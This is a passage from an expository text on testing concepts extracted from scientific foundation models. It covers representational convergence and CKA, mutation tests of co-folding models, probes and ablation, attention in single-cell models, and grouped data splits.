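Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that a concept is real if both learned from the same flawed data. Suppose they would agree on a real concept 90% of the time. If they would agree on an artefact only 1% of the time, their agreement multiplies the odds that the concept is real by 90. If they would agree on an artefact 60% of the time because their data share the same flaws, it multiplies those odds by only 1.5. For example, single-cell sequencing often misses weakly active genes, so agreement between scGPT and Geneformer could partly reflect which genes are easy to detect.

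### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known version of the argument appears in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and captions are both shadows of the world, and a network that models either well enough should learn something about the world itself.

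Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones varied more. They also compared vision models with language models, using photographs and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the photographs. But the similarity reached only 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1, and they left open whether that counts as strong similarity.

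"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for just a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. The bias towards simplicity is also a rival explanation for agreement, because it could lead networks to the same simple pattern even if the domain is more complicated.

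Their mathematical argument concerns an idealised network that learns which observations tend to occur together. The similarity it assigns to observations a and b approaches, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

which is positive if a and b occur together more often than they would by chance. If photographs and captions each recorded every event without losing anything, both would lead to the same values. *Reality and Practice* accepts this mathematics but rejects the Platonic reading, because the end point is only a statistic about what occurs together in the data. In the two-hospital example, the first hospital's mark and the disease appear together in 40% of scans, compared with 25% if they were unrelated. The formula gives log 1.6, or about 0.47. Ideal networks trained on those scans would all converge on that value, and all would treat the mark as related to the disease.

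### Measuring similarity

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common way to compare two networks. Researchers run the same n inputs through both and subtract each unit's average activation. For each network they then make a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, by multiplying the two lists of activations unit by unit and adding up the results. If the tables are K and L,

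CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs i and j. The score is 1 if the tables are identical apart from overall scale.

Reordering the units, rotating the activations or rescaling them all equally does not change the CKA score, but stretching them more in some directions than in others can. The two small networks that both computed x₁ + x₂ would score only 0.72 if the inputs were independent and equally variable. The tables also contain no information about individual units or features, so even a score of 1 would not show that both networks have a separate feature for zinc binding.

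Unrelated networks can also score well. Each table includes every input's similarity to itself. With many units and few inputs, these entries are much larger than the others in both tables, which makes the tables look alike. For purely random activations with d units in each network, the expected score is about

d / (n + d)

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity between networks, can give a high score even to unrelated random activations. If each network has 1,000 units, the score is about 0.5 with 1,000 inputs but 0.01 with 100,000. Real activations are less spread out across dimensions than random ones, so the inflation is usually smaller. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that this effect makes wider networks seem more alike. Deeper networks also seem more alike, because researchers often compare every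 pair of layers and report the highest score. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects:

1. Shuffle the inputs for one network, so that its activations no longer line up with the other network's. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
2. Repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers.
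3. Do this many times (they used 200 shuffles in their simulations) and find the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed.
4. Replace the real score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with 0 if s is below τ.

With a τ of 0.5, the correction reduces a raw score of 0.6 to 0.2. Applying it to 204 pairs of vision and language models reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45.

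Gröger and colleagues got a different result with nearest-neighbour overlap, the measure behind the 0.16. For each input, it takes the k most similar inputs in each network and calculates the share the two networks have in common. Unrelated networks score k/(n − 1) on average, however many units they have. With this measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, though not on the distances between them. But shuffling removes only the similarity that arises by chance, so two networks that both responded to hospital marks would keep a high score.

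### How close are the neighbours?

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the neighbour result in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The original test used 1,024 pairs of photographs and captions and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours. In a collection that small, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so both models pick it. In a larger collection, a vision model can match the car to one in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make.

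The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million pairs. Size alone does not explain the drop, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. The overlap between vision and language stayed stable only when k grew with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%. Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words, with agreement still well below that between two vision models. Among newer language models, similarity to vision models also no longer rose with scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge, although it still rose somewhat with scores on tests closer to text prediction.

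This is good evidence that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Two protein models could likewise group proteins into the same families but distinguish binding sites differently. Their agreement would then support a claim about families but not about residues.

### Fifty-nine models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) tested the idea on 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some models receive the positions of atoms in space, others receive a molecule written as a line of text or a protein's sequence, and a few are general language models. The researchers ran structures from five datasets through the models, usually 50,000 per dataset, a sample large enough to keep chance similarity low. They mainly measured similarity with a version of CKA that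 counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models.

Models with the same type of input were strongly aligned. Text-based models of small molecules also resembled some models that receive atomic positions. The molecules were close to their lowest-energy shapes, which the text largely determines, so this resemblance is less surprising. Sequence-based and structure-based protein models were almost twice as similar to each other as the most similar text-based and position-based models of small molecules.

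The more accurately a model predicted the energies of materials, the more it resembled the most accurate one, Meta's UMA. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality. But the test materials came from OMat24, a dataset that UMA had trained on. Training on OMat24 could make other models both more accurate on this test and more similar to UMA. Shared data may not explain the whole trend, since the trend also appeared within families of models, including some whose members differ mainly in size.

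The researchers then used OMol25, a dataset of molecules far from what most of the materials models had seen.

| | Familiar materials (OMat24) | Unfamiliar molecules (OMol25) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Varies between models | Poor for almost all models |
| Information in the representations | Similar in strong models, different in weak ones | Nearly the same in almost all models, but incomplete |
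| Models that resemble each other most | Those with the same training data | Those with the same architecture |

On the unfamiliar molecules, the models agreed because they all missed the same information. They agreed on the overall arrangement of the molecules, but the measure based on close neighbours showed less agreement than it did for familiar materials. A researcher who looked only at overall similarity would have found the most agreement where the models were least reliable.

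Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, reached a less optimistic conclusion about four models that predict the energies of atomic structures. They tried to reconstruct each model's activations from another's with a linear formula. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is about as bad as always guessing the average, the mean error was 0.66, which leaves about 44% of the variance unexplained. Fitting a separate formula to each small neighbourhood reduced the mean error to 0.37. These errors did not surprise them, because training constrains the activations only weakly.

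The two studies are compatible, because models can group similar structures together and still record different details about them. Reconstructing one model's activations from another's can also reveal relationships that a single similarity score does not show. Edamadaka and colleagues found that a version of the model MACE trained on small organic molecules differed from nearly all the materials models, including other versions of MACE. Chorna and colleagues found that a version trained on materials could reproduce the organic version's activations for organic structures with an error of 0.02, while the error in the other direction was 0.36. The materials version therefore contained almost all the information in the organic version, plus information the organic version lacked.

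### Separating the possible causes

Models can agree for several reasons besides a common cause in the domain. Each reason calls for a different comparison.

| What the models may share | Comparison | Result that favours a cause in the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Train them on collections from separate sources | They still agree on the concept |
| Preprocessing or labels | Process or label the same examples in different ways | The concept appears in every version |
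| A preference for simple features | Retrain them on scrambled data that keep the simple patterns | They no longer agree on the concept |
| A confounder | Measure the same objects under different conditions | The concept follows the object and not the conditions |

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small networks with the same design and varied the share of training examples that the two had in common. In nearly all cases, CKA rose with the overlap. In another experiment, both networks received identical pictures of coloured shapes and digits but learned to label different sets of properties. The more properties they both had to label, the more similar they became. Some of the agreement between large models may therefore come from overlapping data and similar tasks, though these experiments cannot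 show how much. As in the two-hospital example, new examples from the same source would not rule out shared data as the cause.

Labels are a particular concern for models of matter. Most of the materials models in Edamadaka and colleagues' study learned from computer calculations that use versions of one approximation, PBE, so they could converge on its errors as well as on the behaviour of atoms. Chorna and colleagues compared two copies of MACE whose training data differed only in the approximation used to calculate the labels. The two copies' activations differed about as much as those of copies trained on different datasets. To attribute this difference to the approximation, researchers would also need to know how much two copies differ when only the seed changes.

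Comparing models with different architectures does little to rule out a preference for simple features, because very different networks can share that preference. Lampinen and colleagues showed that simple features can also dominate a similarity score. To check whether simple features explain the agreement, a biologist could shuffle the residues within each protein and retrain both models. Shuffling preserves how often each amino acid occurs but destroys the motifs, so if the models agreed just as well about a supposed motif feature, the feature would probably reflect amino acid frequencies.

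Confounders are harder to rule out, since even separate datasets may contain the same one. For example, pathology models from different developers all encode which medical centre an image came from. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures based on correlation cannot show what a representation is about. If tumours and a certain stain usually appear together, two models can match perfectly whether they respond to the tumour, the stain or either one.

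*The Platonic Universe* (2025) uses observations of the same galaxies by different telescopes to test whether models converge on the underlying physics. If a feature responds to the same galaxies in images from two telescopes, a flaw in one telescope's detector is unlikely to explain it. But the light reaching both telescopes passes through the same dust in the Milky Way, so a feature that responds to this dust would also respond to the same galaxies in both sets of images.

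Disagreement between models does not show that a concept is false, because a domain can have more than one correct description. Physicists can describe a swinging pendulum with Hamilton's equations, which use position and momentum, or with Lagrange's, which use position and velocity, and both predict the same motion. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained networks that could learn either kind of description. As the training data covered more physical systems, the networks tended to converge on one theory, but sometimes they split into groups with different theories. On textbook problems the networks settled on one description or the other, but only the Lagrangian one generalised to less standard problems.

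## Does the concept survive perturbation?

Agreement between models can show that they share a concept, but not that the concept corresponds to the right thing in the world. Researchers can test this more directly by changing the input, for example by mutating a protein, and checking whether the model responds as the real protein would. They can also keep the input fixed and change the model's activations, for example by removing a feature, to learn whether the model uses that feature.

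A network can pass one test and fail the other. In the two-hospital example, the network uses its feature for the hospital's mark, but it does not respond as the domain would. Erasing the mark from a scan changes the diagnosis even though the patient's illness has not changed.

### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Co-folding models predict the structure of a protein together with a ligand, a small molecule that binds to it. Their accuracy suggests that they have learned some of the physics of binding, such as the attraction between opposite charges. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested this by changing proteins and ligands so that binding should fail.

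They used four models: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. The main test case was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. The researchers replaced the 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP in three ways:

- with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains that hold ATP in place
- with phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that should fill the pocket
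- with amino acids as different as possible from the originals in size and polarity

They also changed ligands. They added methyl groups to glucose, which block its hydrogen bonds with an enzyme, and replaced the negatively charged end of ATP with positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel.

The error measure was the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) between the predicted and measured positions of the ligand's atoms:

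RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

Here d₁ is the distance between the two positions of the first atom, and so on. If three atoms are off by 1, 2 and 2 ångströms (Å, a ten-millionth of a millimetre), the RMSD is √3, or about 1.7 Å. By convention, a prediction counts as correct if its RMSD is below 2 Å.

To check that binding really should fail, Masters and colleagues ran physics simulations that estimate how likely the ligand is to stay bound.

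| Change | Simulated probability of staying bound | Where the models put the ligand |
|---|---|---|
| None (CDK2 with ATP) | 0.61 | In or close to the measured position |
| Pocket residues to glycine | 0.42 | All four kept the same binding mode |
| Pocket residues to phenylalanine | 0.00 | Two kept ATP fully in the pocket, and two shifted it but stayed near |
| Pocket residues to dissimilar ones | 0.00 | All four kept ATP in the original site |
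| One methyl group on glucose | 0.81 (0.91 without it) | Chai-1 moved it out, and the others hardly changed |
| Two or more methyl groups on glucose | 0.06 or less | AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold moved it out gradually, and Boltz-1 was slowest to respond |
| One positive group on ATP | 0.00 | Hardly any change |
| Three positive groups on ATP | 0.00 | AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out |

The glycine test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulated ATP often stayed bound through contacts with the protein's backbone, so a model that left ATP in place was not clearly wrong. The phenylalanine and dissimilar-residue tests are much stronger, since the simulated ligand never stayed bound and some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. Masters and colleagues credit Chai-1 with responding to the first methyl group as expected, but the table shows that this ligand usually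 stayed bound in their simulation, so Chai-1 responded too early.

CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so the researchers repeated the mutations on the enzyme MEK1 bound to an inhibitor, a combination that was not in that data. Three models still put the inhibitor almost exactly where it had been before the mutations. The fourth, RoseTTAFold, had not found the right position even without mutations.

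They then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, 78% placed the ligand within 2 Å of its measured position when the binding site was intact, and 42% to 52% still did after the mutations. AlphaFold 3 therefore responds to the binding site, but much less than it should. A co-folding model cannot output "this does not bind" and must put the ligand somewhere, which could explain a bad placement but not high confidence in it. For most of these complexes, though, the expectation that the mutations prevent binding is based on chemical reasoning, and no simulation or experiment confirms it.

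### Why the models barely noticed

Masters and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Most co-folding models receive the protein's sequence along with a multiple sequence alignment, which a search program builds by finding related proteins and lining up their sequences. Mutating 11 residues hardly affects which proteins the search finds, so most of the model's input stays the same.

Two studies of AlphaFold 3 without ligands support this. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) mutated between 5% and 70% of the residues in 200 proteins, choosing substitutions that should do the most damage. With 40% of residues changed, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. ESMFold, which receives no alignment, changed its predictions after far fewer mutations.

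*AlphaInterp* (Feldman and Skolnick, 2026) also examined the activations. AlphaFold 3's internal representation stayed largely stable up to 40% mutation when the model had an alignment, but shifted noticeably at 10% without one. Adding ten randomly chosen relatives restored most of the accuracy lost by removing the alignment, while adding sequences from unrelated proteins did not help. AlphaFold 3 therefore uses real evolutionary information. A concept extracted from it may describe what a protein's relatives have in common but reveal little about the effect of a particular mutation.

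A model that responds more strongly to mutations does not necessarily respond correctly. Feldman and colleagues compared each mutated prediction with the same model's unmutated one, so they could not say whether ESMFold's new structures were right. Their best evidence on accuracy comes from 15 proteins that experiments had shown to switch folds when particular residues change, and AlphaFold 3 mostly kept the original fold for these too. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) instead compares predictions with measured deformations, and reports limited accuracy for both AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, especially for the most disruptive single mutations.

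### Accurate predictions for new ligands

Poor results on sabotaged proteins may seem irrelevant if the models work on real ones. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, tested the models on Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein and a target for antiviral drugs. The researchers had 551 unpublished crystal structures of ligands bound to Mac1, of which 489 were clear enough to score. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. DOCK3.7, a conventional program that fits ligands into a fixed protein structure using approximate physics, placed 40%.

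Accuracy hardly depended on how closely a ligand resembled one available before training, so memorised ligands do not explain this success. But public databases already held up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 structures, so the protein itself was not new. That may be why the result differs from *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, which found across many systems that accuracy rises with similarity to the training data.

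The Mac1 test shows that the models can place new ligands in a known pocket. It can't show whether their predictions would change if the pocket stopped working, because every ligand in the set binds in the same active site. Predicting the protein's own movements was a harder test. In 20 of the structures, a loop had swung open by about 8 Å, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. In 19 others, the backbone had twisted, and AlphaFold 3 predicted four of these twists, along with eight that were not there. It often placed the ligand correctly anyway, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that it has learned patterns of interaction rather than deeper physics.

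They also asked whether the models could tell binders from non-binders among molecules that laboratories had tested on three other proteins. Each score is the chance that a model ranks a binder above a non-binder, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Protein | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Boltz-2 predicted affinity | DOCK3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
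| AmpC β-lactamase | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Taking the molecules from lists that docking had produced may have favoured DOCK3.7. Still, AlphaFold 3's success at placing ligands did not carry over to recognising them.

Even a good ranking may not depend on the binding site. In *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)*, Adury, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) had Boltz-2 rank molecules for JAK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation, then repeated the ranking after destroying the active site with mutations like those Masters and colleagues used. With every key residue changed to alanine, the top 30% of the list still held about 2.2 times as many binders as expected by chance, compared with 3.2 times for the intact site. Much of the ranking must come from something other than the active site, perhaps the ligand's resemblance to known drugs.

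Some perturbations occur naturally. For example, the drug candidate zovegalisib binds to the enzyme PI3Kα in a hidden pocket, away from the usual ATP site. Obendorf, Doering and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models*, found that all four models they tested put it in the ATP site, about 16 Å from its true position. Neither blocking the ATP site nor directing one of the models to the correct pocket helped. This is only one ligand, but a crystal structure shows its true position.

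### Information that a network holds but does not use

Input tests examine only a network's inputs and outputs, so they can show that AlphaFold 3 responds too weakly to a mutation, but not whether it lost the information about the mutated residue or made little use of it. Feldman and Skolnick's results suggest that the network kept the information but made little use of it. A linear probe could identify each residue's amino acid almost perfectly at every stage of the network they examined, although the predicted fold depends little on many of those residues.

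A probe may decode information that the network doesn't use, for several reasons. The simplest is that later layers ignore it, as they did the idle unit in the small network that added two numbers. The information may also be left over from the input, which networks often carry forward from layer to layer. Or the probe may have found something else. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe for parts of speech that succeeds by detecting how common a word is.

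A flexible probe can memorise the answers. Researchers check for this by giving each word a random label and training the same probe to predict it, a control task described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026). If the probe does almost as well on random labels as on real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the network.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects, and found mismatches in both directions between what probes could read from activations and what affected the answer. These networks divide a picture into patches, each with its own activations. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the patches that contained objects, but swapping in activations from another picture did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, yet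 swapping the activations changed the answer. A researcher who relied on probes to find where the count affects the answer would therefore have picked the wrong layer.

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked features in two ways, by how much a probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Many features that mattered to the probe had little influence on the output. A smaller group influenced both the probe and the output, and these are better candidates for features the model uses.

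### Removing a feature

To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers can remove it, which they call ablation. If the feature is a direction v of length 1, they replace the activations h with

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Ablating the direction v = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) gives (0, 4). If this changes the network's output, the network depended on something in that direction. Two small examples show how ablation can mislead.

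| Output formula | Normal values | Normal output | After removing b |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| max(0, a + b − 5) | a = 2, b = 5 always | 2 | 0 |

Removing a feature can have no effect even if the network uses it, and removing an uninformative feature can destroy the output. In the first row, the network uses b, but a has the same function and compensates for its loss. Removing a alone has no effect either. Removing both changes the output, which shows that the network needs one of them. In the second row, b is constant, so it carries no information about the input. Removing it still destroys the output, because the rest of the network was never trained with b = 0.

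Replacing b with its average instead of zero fixes the second example, since the average is 5. But if a feature is always either 0 or 10, it never takes its average value of 5. Activation patching avoids this by copying in a value from another real input, though that value may still be unusual in combination with the other activations.

Patching results also need careful interpretation. Feldman and Skolnick copied AlphaFold 3's internal representation of a well-predicted protein into its predictions for poorly predicted ones, and the model's distance estimates became much more certain. But the part of the model that makes these estimates works directly from that representation, so the new estimates may simply be the distances in the well-predicted protein. The experiment shows where AlphaFold 3's certainty comes from, but not whether the new structure is right for the poorly predicted protein.

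Three controls make such experiments more informative:

1. **Random directions of equal size.** In a layer with 2,560 activations, a random direction holds on average only 1/2,560 of the squared length of h. If the feature holds 4%, removing it takes away about 100 times as much, so it could do more damage whatever it represents. A fairer control shifts h along a random direction by the same distance, |h · v|. Because real activations vary little in most directions, that shift may itself be abnormal, so researchers should also remove other features of similar strength.
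2. **Dose-response.** The researcher removes a quarter of the feature, then half, then all of it. A steady change in the expected output is good evidence. A sudden collapse at the largest dose, especially if random directions cause one too, suggests that the activations have left their normal range.
3. **A prediction fixed in advance.** The researcher writes down the feature, the layer, the dose and the expected change before running the test. With thousands of features and dozens of layers, some ablation will always produce a striking result.

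If a feature in ESM-2 seems to represent zinc binding, we might predict that removing it will make the model worse at filling in hidden cysteines that bind zinc, but no worse at filling in those that form disulfide bonds. If it gets worse at both, the feature probably represents cysteine in general.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) shows why the controls matter. In one model, Chameleon-7B, a probe could read spatial information, and intervening on a single direction had a clear and specific effect. In another, BAGEL, a probe could read the information just as well, but intervening on one direction had no significant effect. Removing 16 directions damaged BAGEL's answers, but not specifically the spatial ones. Without the check for specificity, that damage would have looked like proof that BAGEL uses those directions for spatial reasoning.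 The paper suggests that the spatial information in BAGEL is entangled with the model's general abilities.

### Attention and gene regulation

One of the most thorough tests of this kind in biology examined scGPT and Geneformer, two models of gene activity in single cells. Both use attention to combine information from different genes, and researchers often treat a strong attention weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, checked this interpretation in 37 analyses comprising 153 statistical tests.

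The main data came from an experiment that suppressed 2,024 genes, one at a time, in a leukaemia cell line. If attention reflects regulation, the genes it links most strongly to the suppressed gene should be the ones whose activity changes. Kendiukhov scored this with the AUROC, the chance of ranking a gene that changed above one that did not. He had chosen Geneformer's layer 13 in advance, using separate data from brain cells.

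| What ranks the genes | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention, layer 13 | 0.70 |
| Plain correlation between the two genes' activity | 0.70 |
| Simple properties of each gene (variance, average activity, how often it goes undetected) | 0.81 to 0.88 |

The simple properties don't depend on which gene the experimenters suppressed, so a ranking by variance is the same every time. It works because genes whose activity varies a lot tend to respond to almost anything. A model that combined the three properties scored 0.895, and adding attention lowered the score by 0.0004. In retinal cells, attention scored higher than correlation (0.75 to 0.66), but variance alone scored 0.87, and adding attention again made almost no difference.

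Attention nevertheless reflects known biology. In Geneformer's first layer it partly matches physical contacts between proteins (AUROC 0.64), and in layer 15 it matches a database of regulatory relationships (0.75). Controlling for how similarly two genes behave removed almost none of the regulatory match. But on the leukaemia data, controlling for simple properties of each gene removed about three quarters of that match. Attention could therefore match the database largely by picking out the kinds of gene that appear in it, without representing which genes regulate which.

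Kendiukhov then removed attention heads, the separate units that compute attention, from Geneformer. He ranked the model's 324 heads by how well each matched the regulatory database. The table shows how much the AUROC fell from 0.704.

| Heads removed | Best matches to known regulation | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

None of the drops in the middle column was statistically significant. Kendiukhov concludes that the useful signal is spread across the network and that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. The second conclusion is too strong, because all the drops are tiny and removing 50 random heads did less damage than removing 10. The differences probably depend on which random heads he drew.

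A bigger limitation is that the test seems to measure whether removing heads alters the attention pattern in layer 13, since the starting score of 0.704 is the score for that layer's attention. Removing later components could not affect this score, which would explain why removing all the heads in layer 14, or a different component in layer 15, changed it by exactly zero, while removing the same kind of component in layer 8 lowered it slightly. The exact zeros are therefore not evidence of redundancy.

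Kendiukhov's own checks also suggest that these heads affect Geneformer's outputs. When he made ten of the top-ranked heads spread their attention evenly over all genes, the raw outputs changed about 23 times as much as when he did the same to ten random heads. As he says, this shows that the intervention worked. It also means that the heads can matter for Geneformer's own task, predicting gene activity, while contributing nothing to this particular ranking.

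The evidence against reading attention as a map of gene regulation therefore comes mainly from the comparison with simple gene properties, and less from the ablations, which cover only Geneformer because scGPT has no convenient way to switch heads off. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that he had no positive control, a case in which the method recovers regulation that is known to exist. One could build such a control by simulating cells with a known regulatory network, training a small model on them, and checking whether removing heads reveals which ones the model uses to represent that network.

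## Does the concept hold on new data and under new conditions?

Perturbation tests change one thing at a time, whereas moving to a new hospital, species or instrument changes many at once, including some that nobody thought to test. If a concept describes the domain, it should still hold after such a move, or at least fail where a scientist can explain why. How much we learn from a test on new data depends mainly on how the new data differ from the old.

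### Why a random test set is too easy

Researchers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing. This works if the examples are independent, but scientific data mostly come in groups. Suppose a collection has 1,000 DNA sequences in 100 clusters, each with ten nearly identical sequences that share a label. If a researcher sets aside 100 sequences at random, each has about eight near-copies in the training set. A program that copied the label of the most similar training sequence would get almost every answer right without learning anything general about DNA.

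Simulated galaxies have the same problem. In *Scaling and Cross-Simulation Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for Cosmic-Web Classification*, Thakkar and Shah (2026) trained networks to tell from the positions of galaxies whether each one lies in a void, sheet, filament or knot of dark matter. They tested the networks on whole simulations held out from training. Earlier studies had split the galaxies of a single simulation between training and testing, but neighbouring galaxies sit in the same dark matter, so a test galaxy is hardly new to a network that has trained on its neighbours.

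A grouped split puts every member of a group on the same side. The choice of group determines which conclusions a good score can support.

| What stays on one side | Example | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | All of one person's scans | The concept holds for new patients at the same hospitals |
| Hospital | All records from one hospital | It holds at other hospitals with similar patients and equipment |
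| Sequence cluster | All proteins above a chosen similarity | It holds for relatives more distant than that |
| Species | All genomes from one species or genus | It holds for species about as distantly related |
| Instrument | All images from one scanner | It holds for other scanners of that kind |
| Time | Everything after a certain date | It holds for a while longer in the same places |

A hospital split often changes the scanner, the patients and the treatment together, so a failure does not reveal which of them caused it. The number of groups also limits precision. If scores vary between groups with a standard deviation of s, the uncertainty in their average is about

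s / √G

where G is the number of groups, however many examples each one contains. A test on millions of DNA fragments from 80 genomes has a sample size closer to 80 than to a million.

Near-copies in the training set are one form of data leakage, in which a model, or the researcher studying it, has information that would not be available in the situation the test imitates. In another form, the input reveals the answer, for example when a patient's record mentions the outcome the model has to predict. No split can fix this, because the training and test records both reveal the answer.

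With extracted concepts, test data can leak into the evaluation in several more ways. The network or the autoencoder may have trained on it. The researcher may also have used it to pick one feature out of thousands, or to set the level at which that feature counts as active. The feature that best matches a label on one set of genomes will usually match it less well on the next, because the researcher chose it for its success on the first.

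### A prophage feature in 80 genomes

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Evo 2, a foundation model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. One of the autoencoder's features, f/19746, seemed to mark prophages, which are stretches of DNA that phages (viruses that infect bacteria) have inserted into a bacterium's genome. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the feature activated on annotated prophages, including a defective one.

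The prophage feature also activated on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of foreign DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections. When the developers scrambled the spacers, the feature still activated, which they took as evidence that Evo 2 associates spacers with phages and has not just memorised phage sequences. But a scrambled spacer no longer contains a phage sequence, so the feature was probably responding to the repeated DNA on either side. The label "prophage" therefore describes only part of what activates the feature.

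Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes from 47 species, in which experts had located 386 prophages. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of phage stretches the method finds and misses. TN and FP are the numbers of bacterial stretches it correctly leaves unflagged and wrongly flags as phage. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. Accuracy would be misleading because a method that never reported a prophage would be right about most of the genome.

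The MCC also depends on how rare prophages are. Both columns below describe a detector that finds 90% of phage stretches and wrongly flags 5% of bacterial ones.

| | Half phage | One in 20 phage |
|---|---|---|
| Phage stretches found and missed | 900 and 100 | 90 and 10 |
| Bacterial stretches left alone and flagged | 950 and 50 | 1,805 and 95 |
| MCC | 0.85 | 0.64 |

So a score from a balanced test set says little about how the same detector will do on a whole genome.

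In some genomes, f/19746 activated cleanly on the prophages. In others, it was noisy throughout or activated in a few places unrelated to prophages. Lindsey and colleagues applied an algorithm that smooths such signals and merges them into regions, then compared the results with those of other methods.

| Method | Mean MCC |
|---|---|
| geNomad (conventional tool) | 0.794 |
| PHASTER (conventional tool) | 0.786 |
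| Classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| f/19746 alone | 0.636 |
| PhiSpy (conventional tool) | 0.585 |
| VirSorter2 (conventional tool) | 0.387 |

This is a respectable result for a single feature that nobody trained to find prophages. The gap between the feature and the classifier is only 0.044. If the difference between the two methods varied from genome to genome with a standard deviation of 0.3, the uncertainty in the average difference would be about 0.03, and the gap could easily be due to chance. The gap between the feature and the best conventional tools is much larger. These tools look for known phage genes, which gives them an advantage in well-studied bacteria. PHASTER's developers had also annotated 23 of the prophages in the answer key, but geNomad has no such link to the key and still did best.

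The test is also less independent than it looks. Evo 2's training data probably included many of these genomes. Lindsey and colleagues also searched for the best smoothing and merging settings for each model. Their description suggests they did this on the same 80 genomes, and if so, the language models' scores are somewhat too high.

### What the controls covered

Lindsey and colleagues ran two controls on classifiers that label short DNA fragments as phage or bacterial. They did not run either control on f/19746 itself.

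A copy of Evo 2 with random weights served as a baseline. On fragments of 8,000 letters, a linear probe for telling phages from bacteria scored 0.974 with the trained model's activations and 0.704 with the random copy's. Training clearly helped, but much of the difference between phages and bacteria was already easy to read from the input. The random copy scored lower, 0.618, on fragments of 2,000 letters, as one would expect if the probe relied on simple statistics such as the frequency of each letter, which can be measured more reliably in longer fragments. Training helped another model, DNABERT-2, much less. At 4,000 letters, the probe scored 0.734 with the trained version and 0.650 with the random one.

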